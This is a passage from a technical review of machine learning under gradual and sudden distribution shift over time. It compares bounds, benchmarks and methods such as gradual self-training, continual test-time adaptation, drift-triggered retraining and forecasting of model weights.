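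|d_i − d_j| ≤ λ for all periods i and j

This condition includes the future period. Their main theorem bounds the error of any model in the next period. In a slightly simplified form, it is

error in the next period ≤ error on the predicted distribution + (G/√2)·(√d̄ + √λ)

where d̄ is the average of the past errors d_i and G is the range of the loss, which is 1 if the loss counts mistakes. Again the step size is missing. Wang, Xu and colleagues state that the pattern must be stable but "not necessarily slow". They give the example of the numbers 100, 202 and 301, which suggest that the next will be about 400, whereas −20, 1300 and 4 suggest nothing. This contradicts the literal reading of Wild-Time's claim.

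They also write that a small λ suggests high predictability, but the average error d̄ has to be small as well. In (b), λ is 0 even though the direction of the threshold's next step is random. Among rules that move the threshold by a fixed amount, the best for (b) is to leave it where it is, and that rule is wrong by 0.01 every year, so its error never varies. But d̄ is about 0.007, and the bound allows for about 6% mistakes next year, when the true figure is 1%. In (a), both d̄ and λ are 0.

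The map also can't predict when the regular jumps in (c) will happen, because its only input is the present distribution, which is the same in the first year of a ten-year stretch as in the last. If each ten-year stretch counts as one period, the rule "swap the two thresholds" is exact. *Generalizing across Temporal Domains with Koopman Operators* (2024) uses a similar consistency condition and lists "non-Markov" change, in which the next distribution depends on more than the present one, as a difficult case. The change in (c) is non-Markov when each year is a period.

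### Giving the model a calendar

*Prospective learning* solves this problem by letting predictions depend on the date. In *Prospective Learning*, De Silva, Ramesh and colleagues (2024) define a learner that uses past data to choose a sequence of models h_1, h_2, …, one for every future time. Its *prospective risk* is the expected loss of this sequence, averaged over all future times. The learner succeeds in the strong sense if, with enough past data, its risk is very likely to come arbitrarily close to the lowest that any learner could achieve from the same data. It succeeds in the weak sense if it reliably beats chance by some fixed amount.

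Ordinary ERM returns one model for all future times, and De Silva and colleagues prove that it can fail even in the weak sense. In their simplest example, the label is 1 with probability 0.2 at odd steps and 0.8 at even steps. Any fixed prediction is wrong half the time in the long run, whereas predicting 0 at odd steps and 1 at even steps is wrong 20% of the time. More data doesn't help because ERM ignores the date.

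Their remedy, *prospective ERM*, chooses the sequence of models with the lowest average loss on the past, where each past example counts against the model for its own date. (The formal version takes the largest of several such averages, over different lengths of history.) De Silva and colleagues prove that this succeeds in the strong sense for any finite family of data-generating processes that meets two conditions:

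- The sequences available to the learner, whose number may grow over time, include some whose risk approaches the best possible.
- The gap between a sequence's average past loss and its long-run future loss shrinks to zero, for all available sequences at once.

The second condition replaces the usual assumption that future data will resemble past data. The data may change completely, as long as a dated sequence of models that did well in the past continues to do well. Neither condition limits how far the distribution can move in one step.

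The best possible risk may still be high. De Silva and colleagues also consider a label that switches at each step with probability 0.9. Someone who knows this rule and the present label will be wrong 10% of the time one step ahead, 18% two steps ahead and about 45% ten steps ahead. The error rate h steps ahead is (1 − 0.8^h)/2. Nobody can beat chance on average over an infinite future, but the best risk falls to 0.357 if each step counts 10% less than the one before.

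A label that stays the same with probability 0.9 gives exactly the same errors at every horizon as one that changes with probability 0.9, so it is no more predictable. The only difference is that the best prediction is frozen for the slow label and alternates for the fast one.

In practice, prospective ERM can be an ordinary neural network that receives the date as an extra input. De Silva and colleagues tested this on a task whose correct labels reversed every 20 steps. The network's risk fell towards zero, while three methods that ignored the date did far worse. The network received the date as a set of waves with periods of 2, 4, 6 and more steps, which suits a task that repeats every 40 steps.

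Results depend heavily on how the date enters the model. *Prospective Learning in Retrospect* (Bai, Shuai and colleagues, 2025) compared encoding the date as waves with encoding it as powers of time (t, t², t³ and so on) on two processes, one much like (c) and one like (a). Waves worked best when the labels reversed every ten steps, where powers did poorly. Powers worked best when the data moved steadily in one direction. In effect, the researcher has to guess the type of pattern in advance, and the first condition of the theorem fails if the guess is wrong.

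*Temporal Domain Generalization with Drift-Aware Dynamic Neural Networks* calls adding time as an input "simple yet problematic", because the effects of the other inputs may also change with time. A deep network can learn such interactions, but a simple model may not. When Wang, Xu and colleagues added the period's number to linear models on two simulated datasets, average accuracy rose only from 68.3% to between 69.3% and 70.0%. A likely reason is that adding a number to a linear score can shift the boundary between the classes but can't rotate it. Two of their three encodings also gave each period its own input, and a model can't learn how to use the input for a period it has never seen.

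The theorem also gives no bound on how much history is needed. De Silva and colleagues can calculate this for periodic processes, but their general result concerns the limit of unlimited data. *Optimal Control of the Future via Prospective Learning with Control* (Bai, Acharyya and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to decisions that affect future data, and lists the rate of learning from limited data as an open problem. In Bai, Shuai and colleagues' experiments, a network needed about 250 samples, one per step, to learn labels that reversed every ten steps, which is more than twelve full cycles. Yearly datasets have many examples per year, which should help, but few cover even two cycles of a slow pattern.

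### What gradual change contributes

The best argument for Wild-Time's claim starts with the near future. If the threshold never moves by more than Δ a year, this year's model is off by at most hΔ after h years, whatever the pattern. With a sudden shift, next year's threshold could be anywhere. However, the hΔ limit applies to a frozen model as much as to one that extrapolates.

Gradual change also produces data from which to estimate its course while it is still happening. A fashion that spreads over forty years, for example, appears in many yearbooks, whereas a school's first overnight rule change may be impossible to predict from earlier data. Yao and colleagues may have had this in mind.

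The size of this advantage can be calculated for a threshold that rises in a straight line. Suppose a researcher measures it once a year, with a typical error σ, for n years. The typical error of a forecast h years ahead from the best-fitting line is

σ · √(1/n + 12·(h + (n − 1)/2)² / (n·(n² − 1)))

With a rise of 0.01 a year and σ = 0.02, this gives:

| Forecast based on | Typical error 1 year ahead | Typical error 20 years ahead |
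|---|---|---|
| last measurement, no trend | 0.022 | 0.20 |
| line through 4 years | 0.024 | 0.19 |
| line through 10 years | 0.014 | 0.054 |
| line through 40 years | 0.006 | 0.011 |

The trend is very useful with forty measurements and almost worthless with four. The formula does not include the speed of the rise, so a threshold that rises by 0.02 a year is just as easy to forecast as one that rises by 0.01. The faster trend is also easier to distinguish from noise. Forecasting is easier when the change follows a simple curve and has been measured many times. A gradual shift may meet both conditions, but so may a series of regular jumps.

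### Long horizons, turning points and short records

The calculation assumes that the line continues. *FreKoo++* allows more complicated paths, in which a model's parameters follow a sum of components that can oscillate, grow or fade. If no component grows, the error in the predicted path after H years is at most

ε_b + B·H·ε_λ

plus a constant for short-lived fluctuations that the method doesn't try to forecast. Here ε_b is the total error in the estimated sizes of the components at the end of training, ε_λ is the total error in their frequencies and rates of decay, and B is the size of the largest component. Small errors in the estimated rates therefore grow in proportion to the horizon. If a component grows by a rate ρ, the bound grows by a further factor of up to e^{ρH}, which for 5% a year is 2.7 after twenty years and 7.4 after forty. All of this holds only if the same components continue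 after training ends.

A long record can't guarantee that a trend will continue. Suppose the threshold follows a wave that repeats every 160 years and swings 0.25 to either side of its midpoint. A researcher measures it for 41 years in the middle of its rise, with a typical error of 0.02. The best straight line stays within 0.008 of the wave during that period, so the researcher can't reliably tell the two apart. Twenty years after training ends, the line is too high by 0.12, while a model frozen at the end of training is off by 0.073. Forty years after training ends, the wave has returned to its level at the end of training, so the frozen model is exactly right and the line is off by 0.38.

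Any trend on a limited scale must eventually stop or reverse. Even the steadily moving threshold in (a) would reach 1 after 55 years, and then no student could count as a girl.

One way to limit the damage is to stay within the range of past models. *Scaling Up Temporal Domain Generalization via Temporal Experts Averaging* forecasts where the next model will lie, but uses the forecast only to choose a weighted average of models for past periods. The weights are non-negative and add up to 1. If each model were a threshold, the average in (a) could never exceed this year's 0.45, although the true value in twenty years is 0.65. Lampert's method allows negative weights, so it can go beyond the range of past models, which helps more if the trend continues but does more harm if it reverses.

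When records are short, the choice between these approaches depends largely on assumption. The headlines in Wild-Time cover four training years, so there are only three yearly steps. A threshold that moves at random would go in the same direction in all three steps one time in four. The hospital records have only two training blocks, and the single step between them fits a steady trend, a random movement and a jump equally well.

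## Experiments that vary the speed of the shift

Researchers who create a shift themselves can choose its speed and give the slow and fast versions the same endpoints and number of examples. Making the two versions equally difficult on average is harder. A slow ramp from clear to blurred photographs includes many that are only slightly blurred, so even a frozen model will make fewer mistakes on it than on a sequence that is fully blurred from the start.

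### Rotating digits and changing portraits

Kumar and colleagues tested gradual self-training on three datasets. The model gets labels only for the first period and is scored only on the last, so mildly shifted examples from the intermediate periods can't raise its score.

- **Gaussians.** Each of two classes is a cloud of points in 100 dimensions. The center and shape of each cloud move steadily from a random start to a random end. The model gets 500 labeled points and then 5,000 unlabeled ones in ten batches.
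- **Rotating MNIST.** The model learns from 5,000 labeled handwritten digits, which the researchers rotated by 0 to 5 degrees. It then gets 42,000 unlabeled digits at angles that rise from 5 to 60 degrees, in batches of 2,000, so each batch is about 2.6 degrees further round than the last. The test digits are at 55 to 60 degrees. Each digit appears at only one angle, so the model can't follow a single image as it turns.
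- **Portraits.** The yearbook photographs come in seven unlabeled batches of 2,000 between the labeled period and the test period.

The comparison includes the frozen model, direct adaptation to the last period, and a *pooled* method, which self-trains on all the unlabeled examples together and ignores their order. The table gives percent accuracy on the last period, averaged over five runs.

| Method | Gaussians | Rotating MNIST | Portraits |
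|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 47.7 | 31.9 | 75.3 |
| Direct adaptation | 49.6 | 33.0 | 76.9 |
| Pooled self-training | 92.5 | 38.0 | 78.9 |
| Gradual self-training | 98.8 | 87.9 | 83.8 |

For the Gaussians and the digits, comparing direct adaptation with gradual self-training is a nearly ideal test of sudden against gradual shift. Direct adaptation corresponds to the digits jumping straight to their final angle. The endpoints are the same, and Kumar and colleagues gave direct adaptation as many unlabeled examples as gradual self-training received over the whole path. They couldn't match the number of examples for the portraits because no extra photographs from the last period were available. The pooled method is the fairer comparison there, since it uses the same pictures as gradual self-training.

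On the Gaussians, pooling accounts for 43 of the 49 points that gradual self-training gains over direct adaptation, so most of the benefit comes from having intermediate data at all. On the digits, pooling accounts for only 5 of the 55 points, so nearly all of the benefit comes from using the data in order.

The gain on the portraits is much smaller. Gradual self-training recovers 8.5 of the roughly 22 points that the frozen model loses between the first period and the last. Its lead over direct adaptation shrinks from 7 points to 3 when the models make 50% more passes over the data in each round, because direct adaptation rises to 80.7% while gradual self-training stays at 83.9%.

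Kumar and colleagues also repeated the experiment with batches of 1,000, which halves the size of each step and doubles the number of steps. Accuracy on the portraits stayed at 83.8%. On the digits it rose from 87.9% to 90.4%, but the frozen model was also almost 4 points better in that repeat, so the rise may be due to chance. Once the steps are small enough for self-training to work, making them smaller seems to improve accuracy little.

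Gradual self-training also needed regularization to work well, even when the steps were small. In another version, the researchers rotated the same set of digits by 3 degrees at a time, up to 60 degrees. Gradual self-training reached 87% to 93% with regularization and 54% to 56% without it. Increasing the number of digits from 2,000 to 20,000 did not improve the results without regularization. On the portraits, gradual self-training without regularization reached only 76.5%, about the same as direct adaptation.

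### The same rotation as mixture drift

Kumar and colleagues then kept the first and last periods of rotating MNIST but changed the path between them. They filled the batches with digits rotated by either 0 to 5 degrees or 55 to 60 degrees, instead of rotating every digit a little further in each batch. The share of strongly rotated digits rose by 5 percentage points per batch, from 5% to 100%. Gradual self-training now reached 33.5%, compared with 33.0% for direct adaptation. The difference is well within the uncertainty of either figure, so the benefit of gradual change had disappeared.

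This happens because the model retrains on labels it produces itself. In the incremental version, a model that is 97% to 98% accurate on nearly upright digits first labels digits rotated only a few degrees further. It gets most of them right, retrains on these labels, and then labels the digits in the next few degrees. By the time it reaches digits at 60 degrees, it has already trained on digits at 57.

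In the mixture, the first batch contains digits at 55 to 60 degrees, and the original model misclassifies 68% of them. These digits make up only 5% of the batch, so the mistakes affect just 3% or 4% of its labels and the step looks small. But the model has no digits at 20 or 40 degrees to learn from, so it can't learn what a rotated digit looks like. Retraining teaches it to repeat its own predictions, and it makes the same predictions about more digits in each later batch.

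This failure depends on the absence of labels. With labels, a first batch of 2,000 would contain 100 labeled examples of the final rotation. Mixture drift could then help a tracking method prepare for that rotation long before most of the data had changed.

Most natural shifts, including the one in the portraits, probably combine both forms. This may be one reason self-training gains much less on the portraits than on the digits.

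### Adapting to corrupted photographs

Researchers often evaluate test-time adaptation methods on photographs to which they have added *corruptions* such as noise, blur or fog. *Continual Test-Time Domain Adaptation* (2022) compares a sudden and a gradual sequence of 15 corruptions, applied to small photographs of ten kinds of object. In the sudden sequence, the type of corruption changes abruptly and every image is at the highest of five severity levels. In the gradual sequence, each corruption rises from level 1 to level 5 and falls back to level 1 before the next begins.

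The paper tests three ways of adapting. The simplest re-estimates the average and spread of the network's internal signals from each batch of images, without changing the learned weights. TENT also adjusts some of the weights to make the model's predictions more confident. CoTTA, which the paper introduces, trains on pseudolabels from an average of recent versions of the model and regularly resets a few randomly chosen weights to their original values. The figures are error rates in percent.

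| Method | Sudden sequence | Gradual sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 43.5 | 24.8 |
| Re-estimated signal statistics | 20.4 | 13.7 |
| TENT | 20.7 | 30.7 |
| CoTTA | 16.2 | 10.4 |

CoTTA makes fewer errors on the gradual sequence than on the sudden one, but so does the frozen model, because the gradual sequence's images are milder, with an average severity of about 2.8 instead of 5. CoTTA removes 63% of the frozen model's errors in the sudden sequence and 58% in the gradual one. Re-estimating the statistics removes 53% and 45%. By this measure, adaptation helps slightly less when the change is gradual.

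TENT does worse on the gradual sequence than on the sudden one, despite the milder images, and worse there than a model that never adapts. But the gradual sequence is also longer, so this doesn't show that slow change is harmful either. *Adaptive Cascading Network for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (2024), which uses the same design, reports 135 steps in the gradual sequence and 15 in the sudden one. If every step has the same number of images, TENT makes nine times as many updates on the gradual sequence, each of which could reinforce its mistakes.

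An experiment with street scenes supports this explanation. The model labels each part of an image as road, car, person and so on, while the images cycle through fog, night, rain and snow ten times. TENT's score on night scenes falls from 40.2 in the first cycle to 29.8 in the tenth, while the frozen model stays at 40.3. The conditions and the jumps between them are the same in every cycle, so the decline must come from continued updating.

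The two versions therefore differ in severity, which improves results on the gradual one, and in length, which can worsen them. *Robust Mean Teacher for Continual and Gradual Test-Time Adaptation* (2022) uses the same two patterns of severity, so comparing its sudden and gradual scores has the same problem.

In *RDumb*, Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023) built *Continually Changing Corruptions* (CCC), a benchmark that fixes the first problem. It applies two corruptions to each photograph and lowers the severity of one while raising that of the other, in steps of a quarter level. At every point, the researchers choose the combination that keeps the accuracy of a frozen reference network as close as possible to a target of 34%, 17% or 2%, so a slow transition contains no easier stretch in the middle. They found these combinations by testing the network on more than 463 million corrupted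 images.

The benchmark has three speeds, with 1,000, 2,000 or 5,000 images at each small step. Every run contains 7.5 million images, and difficulty is the same at every speed. The fastest runs have five times as many steps as the slowest, so they change more in total. The slow runs are still no easier for a frozen model, because its accuracy stays level however much the corruption changes.

The main results average over the three speeds, so they don't show the effect of speed. They can still be roughly compared with results on an older benchmark in which corruptions change suddenly, because the frozen network scores about the same on that benchmark as on the medium difficulty of CCC. The table gives accuracy in percent. ETA and EATA refine TENT by giving more weight to confident predictions and skipping redundant images, and EATA also keeps the network's weights close to their original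 values. RDumb, Press and colleagues' own method, uses ETA's updates but returns the model to its original state after every 1,000 updates.

| Method | Sudden changes, 750,000 images | CCC, medium difficulty, 7.5 million images |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Re-estimated signal statistics | 31.5 | 27.9 |
| TENT | 15.6 | 1.4 |
| CoTTA | 34.0 | 7.7 |
| ETA | 43.8 | 1.1 |
| EATA | 41.8 | 35.4 |
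| RDumb | 46.5 | 38.9 |

Every method does worse on the smooth sequence, and three of them nearly stop working. Again, length is a more likely cause than smoothness. Re-estimating statistics from scratch for each batch can't get worse over time, and it loses less than 4 points, probably because pairs of corruptions seem harder to adapt to than single ones. ETA loses 43 points, but RDumb, which makes the same kind of update with regular resets, loses only 8.

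Of the seven earlier methods that keep changing the network's weights, only EATA stayed more accurate than the frozen model at all three difficulties. With a different type of network, EATA also fell below the frozen model, at 38.5% compared with 42.0%. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) finds the same long-run problem on shifts that don't involve corruptions, such as from photographs to drawings. It also points out that RDumb's accuracy drops sharply just after every reset, and that no single interval between resets is likely to suit every case.

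RDumb, the best method on CCC, repeatedly discards what it has learned, whereas on the rotating digits a model had to adapt gradually along the whole rotation to reach the end. This is probably because the digits move steadily further from the labeled data, until the original model is wrong about most of them and can't correct itself. The corruptions in CCC keep changing but never get harder for the original model, so it can adapt to any of them from scratch. This suggests that gradual change helps self-training only when the original model can't adapt directly to the final data.

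Driving data could offer a more realistic test. *SHIFT* (Sun, Segu et al., 2022) presents a simulated dataset with both discrete and continuous changes in cloud, rain, fog, time of day and the number of cars and pedestrians. A simulator can produce the same rainstorm suddenly or gradually. A fair comparison would have to score the model only after the storm reaches full strength, or account for the light rain in the gradual version.

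### Noticing slow change and responding to it

A developer who can't retrain a model constantly may wait for signs that the data have changed. Slow change can make this harder because it gives no clear signal. Cerqueira and colleagues found this problem with most of the drift detectors they tested, and two studies from 2026 also examine how it affects repairing the model.

*Drift-to-Action Controllers* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that monitors unlabeled inputs for drift and requests a few labels to check the model's error rate. It then decides whether to adjust the model, retrain it, return to an earlier version or hand difficult cases to a person. The researchers tested it on three versions of a stream of small photographs, one with a sudden shift and two with ramps of mixture drift. All three versions start and end with the same distributions.

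| Pattern | Steps until first alarm | Steps until recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden shift | 15 | 58 |
| Fast ramp | 16 | 63 |
| Slow ramp | 19 | 72 |

A step is one new image, so the slow ramp delayed the alarm by only 4 images and recovery by 14. The uncertainty is about 2 images for the alarm figure and 5 or 6 for the recovery figure. However, Lamaakal and colleagues count from the midpoint of a ramp, when half of the examples already follow the new distribution. The delays would be longer if counted from the beginning of the ramp.

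The recovery times are hard to interpret. Lamaakal and colleagues define recovery as the moment when the error rate of the system in use is no higher than 20%, and a violation as any step at which it exceeds 20%. They report no violations for any of the three patterns. If the error rate never exceeded 20%, every recovery time should be zero, so the published figures can't all follow the published definitions. The error rate also leaves out cases that the system hands to a person, so "recovery" doesn't necessarily mean that the model has learned the new distribution.

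The slower response did little visible harm. The lowest accuracy on the worst-performing group of examples was 81% with the slow ramp and 82% with the sudden shift.

*When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) measures the effect on accuracy more directly. The main experiment uses simulated streams of 10,000 examples, each with ten numerical features. A weighted sum of the features determines the label, and the weights change after 5,000 examples. In the sudden version, the weights change at once. In the gradual version, they move to their new values over 1,000 examples, which is incremental drift. In the recurring version, the labeling switches back and forth every 1,000 examples.

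The model is a linear classifier that stays fixed between retrainings. Correct labels arrive immediately, but the developer can retrain only 5, 10 or 20 times in the whole stream, and a new model takes some time to enter service. Dasari compares three rules for when to retrain. The first retrains on a fixed schedule, and the second retrains when the recent error rate passes a threshold. The third retrains when ADWIN detects a significant difference between the average errors in an older and a newer stretch of data. The table gives percentage accuracy after the change begins.

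| Rule for retraining | Sudden | Gradual | Recurring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | 70.3 | 71.2 | 56.0 |
| Error threshold | 61.8 | 61.4 | 60.1 |
| ADWIN | 61.4 | 55.2 | 57.8 |
| Never retrain | 48.9 | 50.1 | 52.5 |

The sudden and gradual streams have the same endpoints and length, but the gradual one is slightly easier because the old labeling is still partly right during the transition. The model that never retrains gains 1.2 points from this on the gradual stream. The model retrained on a schedule gains only 0.9 points, so gradual change gives regular retraining no advantage here beyond the easier examples.

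ADWIN loses 6 points when the change is gradual. The error rises too slowly to create a clear difference between the older and newer stretches, so the rule uses only 30% of its permitted retrainings. The error threshold also does badly, mostly because it wastes 66% to 77% of its retrainings on random fluctuations before the change begins, a problem unrelated to speed.

ADWIN's weakness with gradual change did not appear on real network traffic, where the task is to recognize attacks. Dasari created sudden and gradual changes between different samples of this traffic, and ADWIN reached 61.8% after the sudden change and 76.6% after the gradual one. This reversal suggests that the difficulty of detecting slow change depends on the data, but the averages come from only three sets of samples, so it may not be reliable. The fixed schedule did better than ADWIN in both cases, at 88.4% and 90.1%.

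Most of these differences disappear if the model is also updated slightly on every labeled example as it arrives. On the simulated streams, all the rules then reach about 77%, including never fully retraining. These updates don't depend on detecting a change. This suggests that slow change is mainly a problem for systems that wait for an alarm before updating, at least when the model is simple and labels are immediate. Dasari did not test delayed labels.

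### Continuing a rotation into the future

Experiments on extrapolation withhold even the unlabeled data from the future. *Parameter-Efficient Temporal Domain Generalization* (Cai, Song and colleagues, 2026) tests its method, LoTiC, on two datasets that rotate by 18 degrees per period. One consists of points in two interlocking crescents, and the task is to tell which crescent a point belongs to. The other is MNIST. Each period has 200 points or images. The methods train on 15 periods, from 0 to 252 degrees, and are tested on the next five, from 270 to 342 degrees.

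LoTiC starts with a large pretrained network and adds a small correction that changes with time. With W₀ for the original weights, the weights at time *t* are

W(t) = W₀ + B·F_t·A, where F_t = exp(tM)

The matrices A and B stay fixed, and only the small square matrix F_t changes from period to period. Because of the exponential, each step multiplies F_t by the same matrix, exp(M). Once the method has learned M from past periods, it can continue the sequence to any future date. The formula describes some patterns exactly, including a steady rotation.

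The table gives the average error, in percent, over the five unseen periods for the smallest network tested on each dataset. Koodos is an earlier method that models the path of the whole correction instead of a small part of it.

| Method | Crescents | Rotated MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training on all 15 periods | 18.5 | 20.0 |
| Training on the last period only | 12.7 | 45.9 |
| Koodos | 11.9 | 61.3 |
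| LoTiC | 0.6 | 8.6 |

On the crescents, the result also holds for larger networks, including one with 8 billion parameters, where LoTiC's error is 0.9%. Extrapolation can therefore work very well when the change follows a regular rule that the method can represent.

Koodos's results show why the test needs several future periods. On the crescents, it was still accurate one period ahead, but then its boundary between the classes stopped turning. Averaged over all five periods, it was barely better than a frozen model from the last training period.

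The circular path makes part of the test easier. The last unseen angle, 342 degrees, is only 18 degrees from upright, the first training period. Even the most distant unseen angle, 306 degrees, is 54 degrees from the nearest training data. This probably explains why ordinary training does so much better on the digits than training on the last period alone, since only ordinary training includes upright digits. An arc that never returned to its starting point would be a stricter test of extrapolation.

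Because every step is 18 degrees, the experiment can't show whether slower change is easier to extrapolate. One could repeat it with smaller and larger steps, but the result would need careful reading. Suppose points are spread evenly over a disk and a straight line through the center separates two classes. If a model's line is off by θ degrees, it mislabels θ/180 of the points. Now let the true line turn at a constant rate and compare a frozen model with one that continues the trend but misjudges the rate by 1 degree per step:

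| True rotation per step | Average error over five future steps, frozen model | Average error, trend continued | Advantage of continuing the trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 degrees | 10% | 1.7% | 8 points |
| 18 degrees | 30% | 1.7% | 28 points |
| 36 degrees | 60% | 1.7% | 58 points |

Extrapolation helps less when the rotation is slower, because there is less change to predict. The experiment would support Wild-Time's claim only if methods estimated a slow rotation more accurately than a fast one from the same number of periods and examples.

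## How methods perform on real timestamped data

Success on rotating digits doesn't show that a method can continue a real trend, because researchers chose the rule that turns the digits 18 degrees per period, and real portraits and headlines may not follow any rule. To show that, the method has to do better on later data than both ordinary training on all past data together (*pooled* training) and training that favors recent data. The second comparison is needed because a model suited to 1970 will often do fairly well in 1975 without continuing any trend.

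### Thirteen methods on Wild-Time

In 2022 Yao and colleagues compared ordinary training with 12 other methods from four families:

- Four continual-learning methods train on one period after another. Fine-tuning does nothing more, EWC and SI also penalize changes to weights that mattered earlier, and A-GEM rehearses stored examples.
- Five invariant-learning methods look for patterns that hold throughout the training data. GroupDRO concentrates on the group of examples with the highest error, CORAL makes the features of different groups statistically similar, and IRM looks for features on which one classifier is best for every group. Mixup and LISA blend pairs of training examples.
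- Two self-supervised methods, SimCLR and SwaV, learn image features without labels.
- SWA averages the weights that a model passes through during training.

GroupDRO, CORAL and IRM need data divided into groups. Yao and colleagues made the groups by sliding a window of L periods along the training data, which turns T periods into T − L + 1 overlapping groups. With two-year windows, the headlines from 2012 to 2015 become three groups: 2012–13, 2013–14 and 2014–15. Neighboring groups share half their years, and with five-year windows they would share four-fifths, so the groups differ less than individual years do. The methods also ignore the order of the groups.

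The table gives average scores on later periods for some methods. Scores for predicting death in hospital are areas under the ROC curve, and the rest are percentages of correct answers.

| Task | Ordinary training | Fine-tuning | GroupDRO | LISA | SWA | Best of all 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearbook | 79.50 | 81.98 | 77.06 | 83.65 | 84.25 | SWA, 84.25 |
| FMoW-Time | 54.07 | 44.25 | 43.87 | 52.33 | 54.06 | ordinary training, 54.07 |
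| MIMIC-IV, readmission | 61.33 | 62.19 | 56.12 | 56.90 | 59.10 | EWC, 66.40 |
| MIMIC-IV, death | 72.89 | 63.37 | 76.88 | 76.34 | 69.53 | CORAL, 77.98 |
| HuffPost | 70.42 | 69.59 | 69.53 | 69.99 | 70.98 | mixup, 71.18 |
| arXiv | 45.94 | 50.31 | 39.06 | 47.82 | 44.36 | EWC, 50.40 |

No family of methods consistently beat ordinary training, and five different methods came first across the six tasks. Some of the differences may be noise. On the portraits, ordinary training's scores had a standard deviation of 6.2 points, more than the gap between it and the best method.

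In the benchmark by Yao and colleagues, a gradual decline did not predict where following recent data would help. Fine-tuning gained 4.4 points on the preprints but lost 9.8 on the satellite images and almost 10 on death in hospital. Yao and colleagues attribute the gains from sequential training on the preprint and readmission tasks to more gradual change in these datasets, which makes it useful to favour the last few periods. But they also name satellite images and death in hospital as tasks with a clear gradual decline.

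Eight methods from three families also scored oddly close together on the satellite data, between 43.9% and 45.0%. Because the methods differ so much, the similarity more likely comes from something in how Yao and colleagues trained them than from the methods themselves.

Later comparisons reproduced only some of these effects. *Scaling Up Temporal Domain Generalization via Temporal Experts Averaging* used slightly different splits, and sequential training again did worse than pooled training on the satellite images (54.0% against 59.8%). On the preprints, both scored 52.4%, although the paper used the same text model as Wild-Time, DistilBERT.

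None of the 13 methods extrapolates a trend. The invariant methods are designed to find what stays constant, the sequential ones end up fitting the most recent data closely, and the others are designed to learn better features or steadier weights. Their failure therefore isn't evidence against extrapolation, and the paper that makes the claim about extrapolation doesn't test it.

### Forecasting the next model

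Methods for temporal domain generalization do try to continue the change. *Gradient interpolation* gives the model the date as an input. The slope of the model's output with respect to the date then provides a straight-line estimate of its output at a nearby date:

f(x, t) ≈ f(x, s) + (t − s) · ∂f(x, s)/∂s

Training requires this estimate to be accurate too, so that the model changes smoothly enough for the linear approximation to remain accurate slightly beyond the last training date.

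Other methods forecast the weights. DRAIN, from *Temporal Domain Generalization with Drift-Aware Dynamic Neural Networks*, uses a recurrent network that reads the weights of successive past models and generates the next set. Cai, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Continuous Temporal Domain Generalization*, introduced Koodos, which compresses each period's weights into a short list of numbers z and assumes that one fixed matrix K governs how they move:

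dz/dt = K·z

Solving this equation gives z at any date, even if the past data came at irregular intervals, and a decoder turns z back into weights. FreKoo uses a Fourier transform to separate slow from fast changes in the weights and extrapolates only the slow ones. Its August 2026 successor, FreKoo++, learns the cutoff between the two.

Koodos explicitly assumes that the relation between inputs and labels changes gradually. Its paper proves that the ideal weights then also change smoothly, but the proof assumes that each small change in the model's predictions corresponds to exactly one change in its weights. Large networks violate this assumption because many different weight settings give the same predictions. If a developer trained a separate network for each year, the weights could jump even though the data had hardly changed. Koodos reduces this problem by learning the yearly models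 together with the path their weights follow over time.

Weights can also drift for reasons unrelated to the data. In *Koopman Operator Identification of Model Parameter Trajectories for Temporal Domain Generalization (KOMET)*, Hoover, James and colleagues (2026) simulated data that repeated every 100 steps. On tasks with three classes, over 99% of the weights in the final layer kept growing steadily, and the forecast models did no better than chance. A small penalty on large weights fixed this. So these methods need both data that changes smoothly and a training procedure that produces weights that follow a predictable path.

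*FreKoo++* compares most of these methods on real timestamped data. The table gives error rates in percent for the first three tasks and average absolute errors for the last two. The "recent data" column shows the better result from two simple methods: training on only the last period and fine-tuning on each period in turn.

| Task | Pooled training | Recent data | Gradient interpolation | DRAIN | Koodos | FreKoo | FreKoo++ |
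|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearbook portraits | 8.6 | 11.0 | – | 10.5 | 6.6 | – | 5.4 |
| Popularity of online news | 33.8 | 34.0 | 36.4 | 38.3 | 33.5 | 32.3 | 31.1 |
| Electricity demand | 23.0 | 25.8 | 16.9 | 12.7 | – | 9.2 | 10.1 |
| Energy use of appliances | 10.2 | 8.9 | 8.2 | 6.4 | 4.8 | 4.0 | 3.9 |
| House prices, by year | 11.0 | 9.7 | 9.6 | 9.3 | 8.8 | 9.0 | 9.3 |

FreKoo++ beats both simple options on all five tasks, which suggests that it uses more than recency. The older methods are less reliable. DRAIN does worse than pooled training on the portraits and on news popularity, and gradient interpolation also does worse than pooled training on news popularity.

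Every task except the portraits has only one test period, directly after the training period. Repeating the training with different random starts doesn't show whether a method would do as well on another period. The electricity data cover 30 fortnights and the last is used for testing, so the training data include only one earlier example of the same season. The improvement on the electricity data is large, but it could come from a seasonal pattern or something peculiar to that fortnight.

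The results also depend on how researchers divide the data into periods. On house sales from 2013 to 2019, FreKoo++ reduces the price error from 11.0 to 9.3 with yearly periods, and from 19.9 to 8.8 with irregularly spaced one-month windows. Most of the larger gain doesn't require forecasting the weights, since CIDA, an older method that receives the date as an input, reduces the error from 19.9 to 10.2.

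### One method step by step

*Temporal Experts Averaging* (TEA) is a useful method to follow in detail, because its 2025 paper reports what each part contributes. It works like this:

1. Train a base model on all past periods together.
2. Fine-tune the base model on the most recent period, then the one before, and so on back to the earliest, with a penalty that keeps the weights from moving far. Save a model for each period. These are the "experts".
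3. Subtract the base model's weights from each expert's and find the few directions in which the experts differ most. Each expert is now a point with a few coordinates.
4. Forecast each coordinate for the future date with ARIMA, a standard method for time series.
5. Measure the distance d_i from each expert to the forecast point, and give expert i the weight

   α_i = (d_max − d_i)^r / Σ_j (d_max − d_j)^r

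   where d_max is the largest of the distances and r controls how strongly the nearest experts dominate.
6. Average the experts' weights in these proportions to get one model.

Suppose there are three experts, at 1, 2 and 3 on a single coordinate, and the forecast is 4. The distances are 3, 2 and 1. With r = 1, the experts get weights of 0, 1/3 and 2/3, and the averaged model is at 2.67. With r = 5 it is at 2.97, just short of the newest expert. When a trend is steady, the forecast only makes TEA favor recent experts, which a developer could do without a forecast. The forecast could be more useful if it were closer to an earlier period, for example because a fashion was returning.

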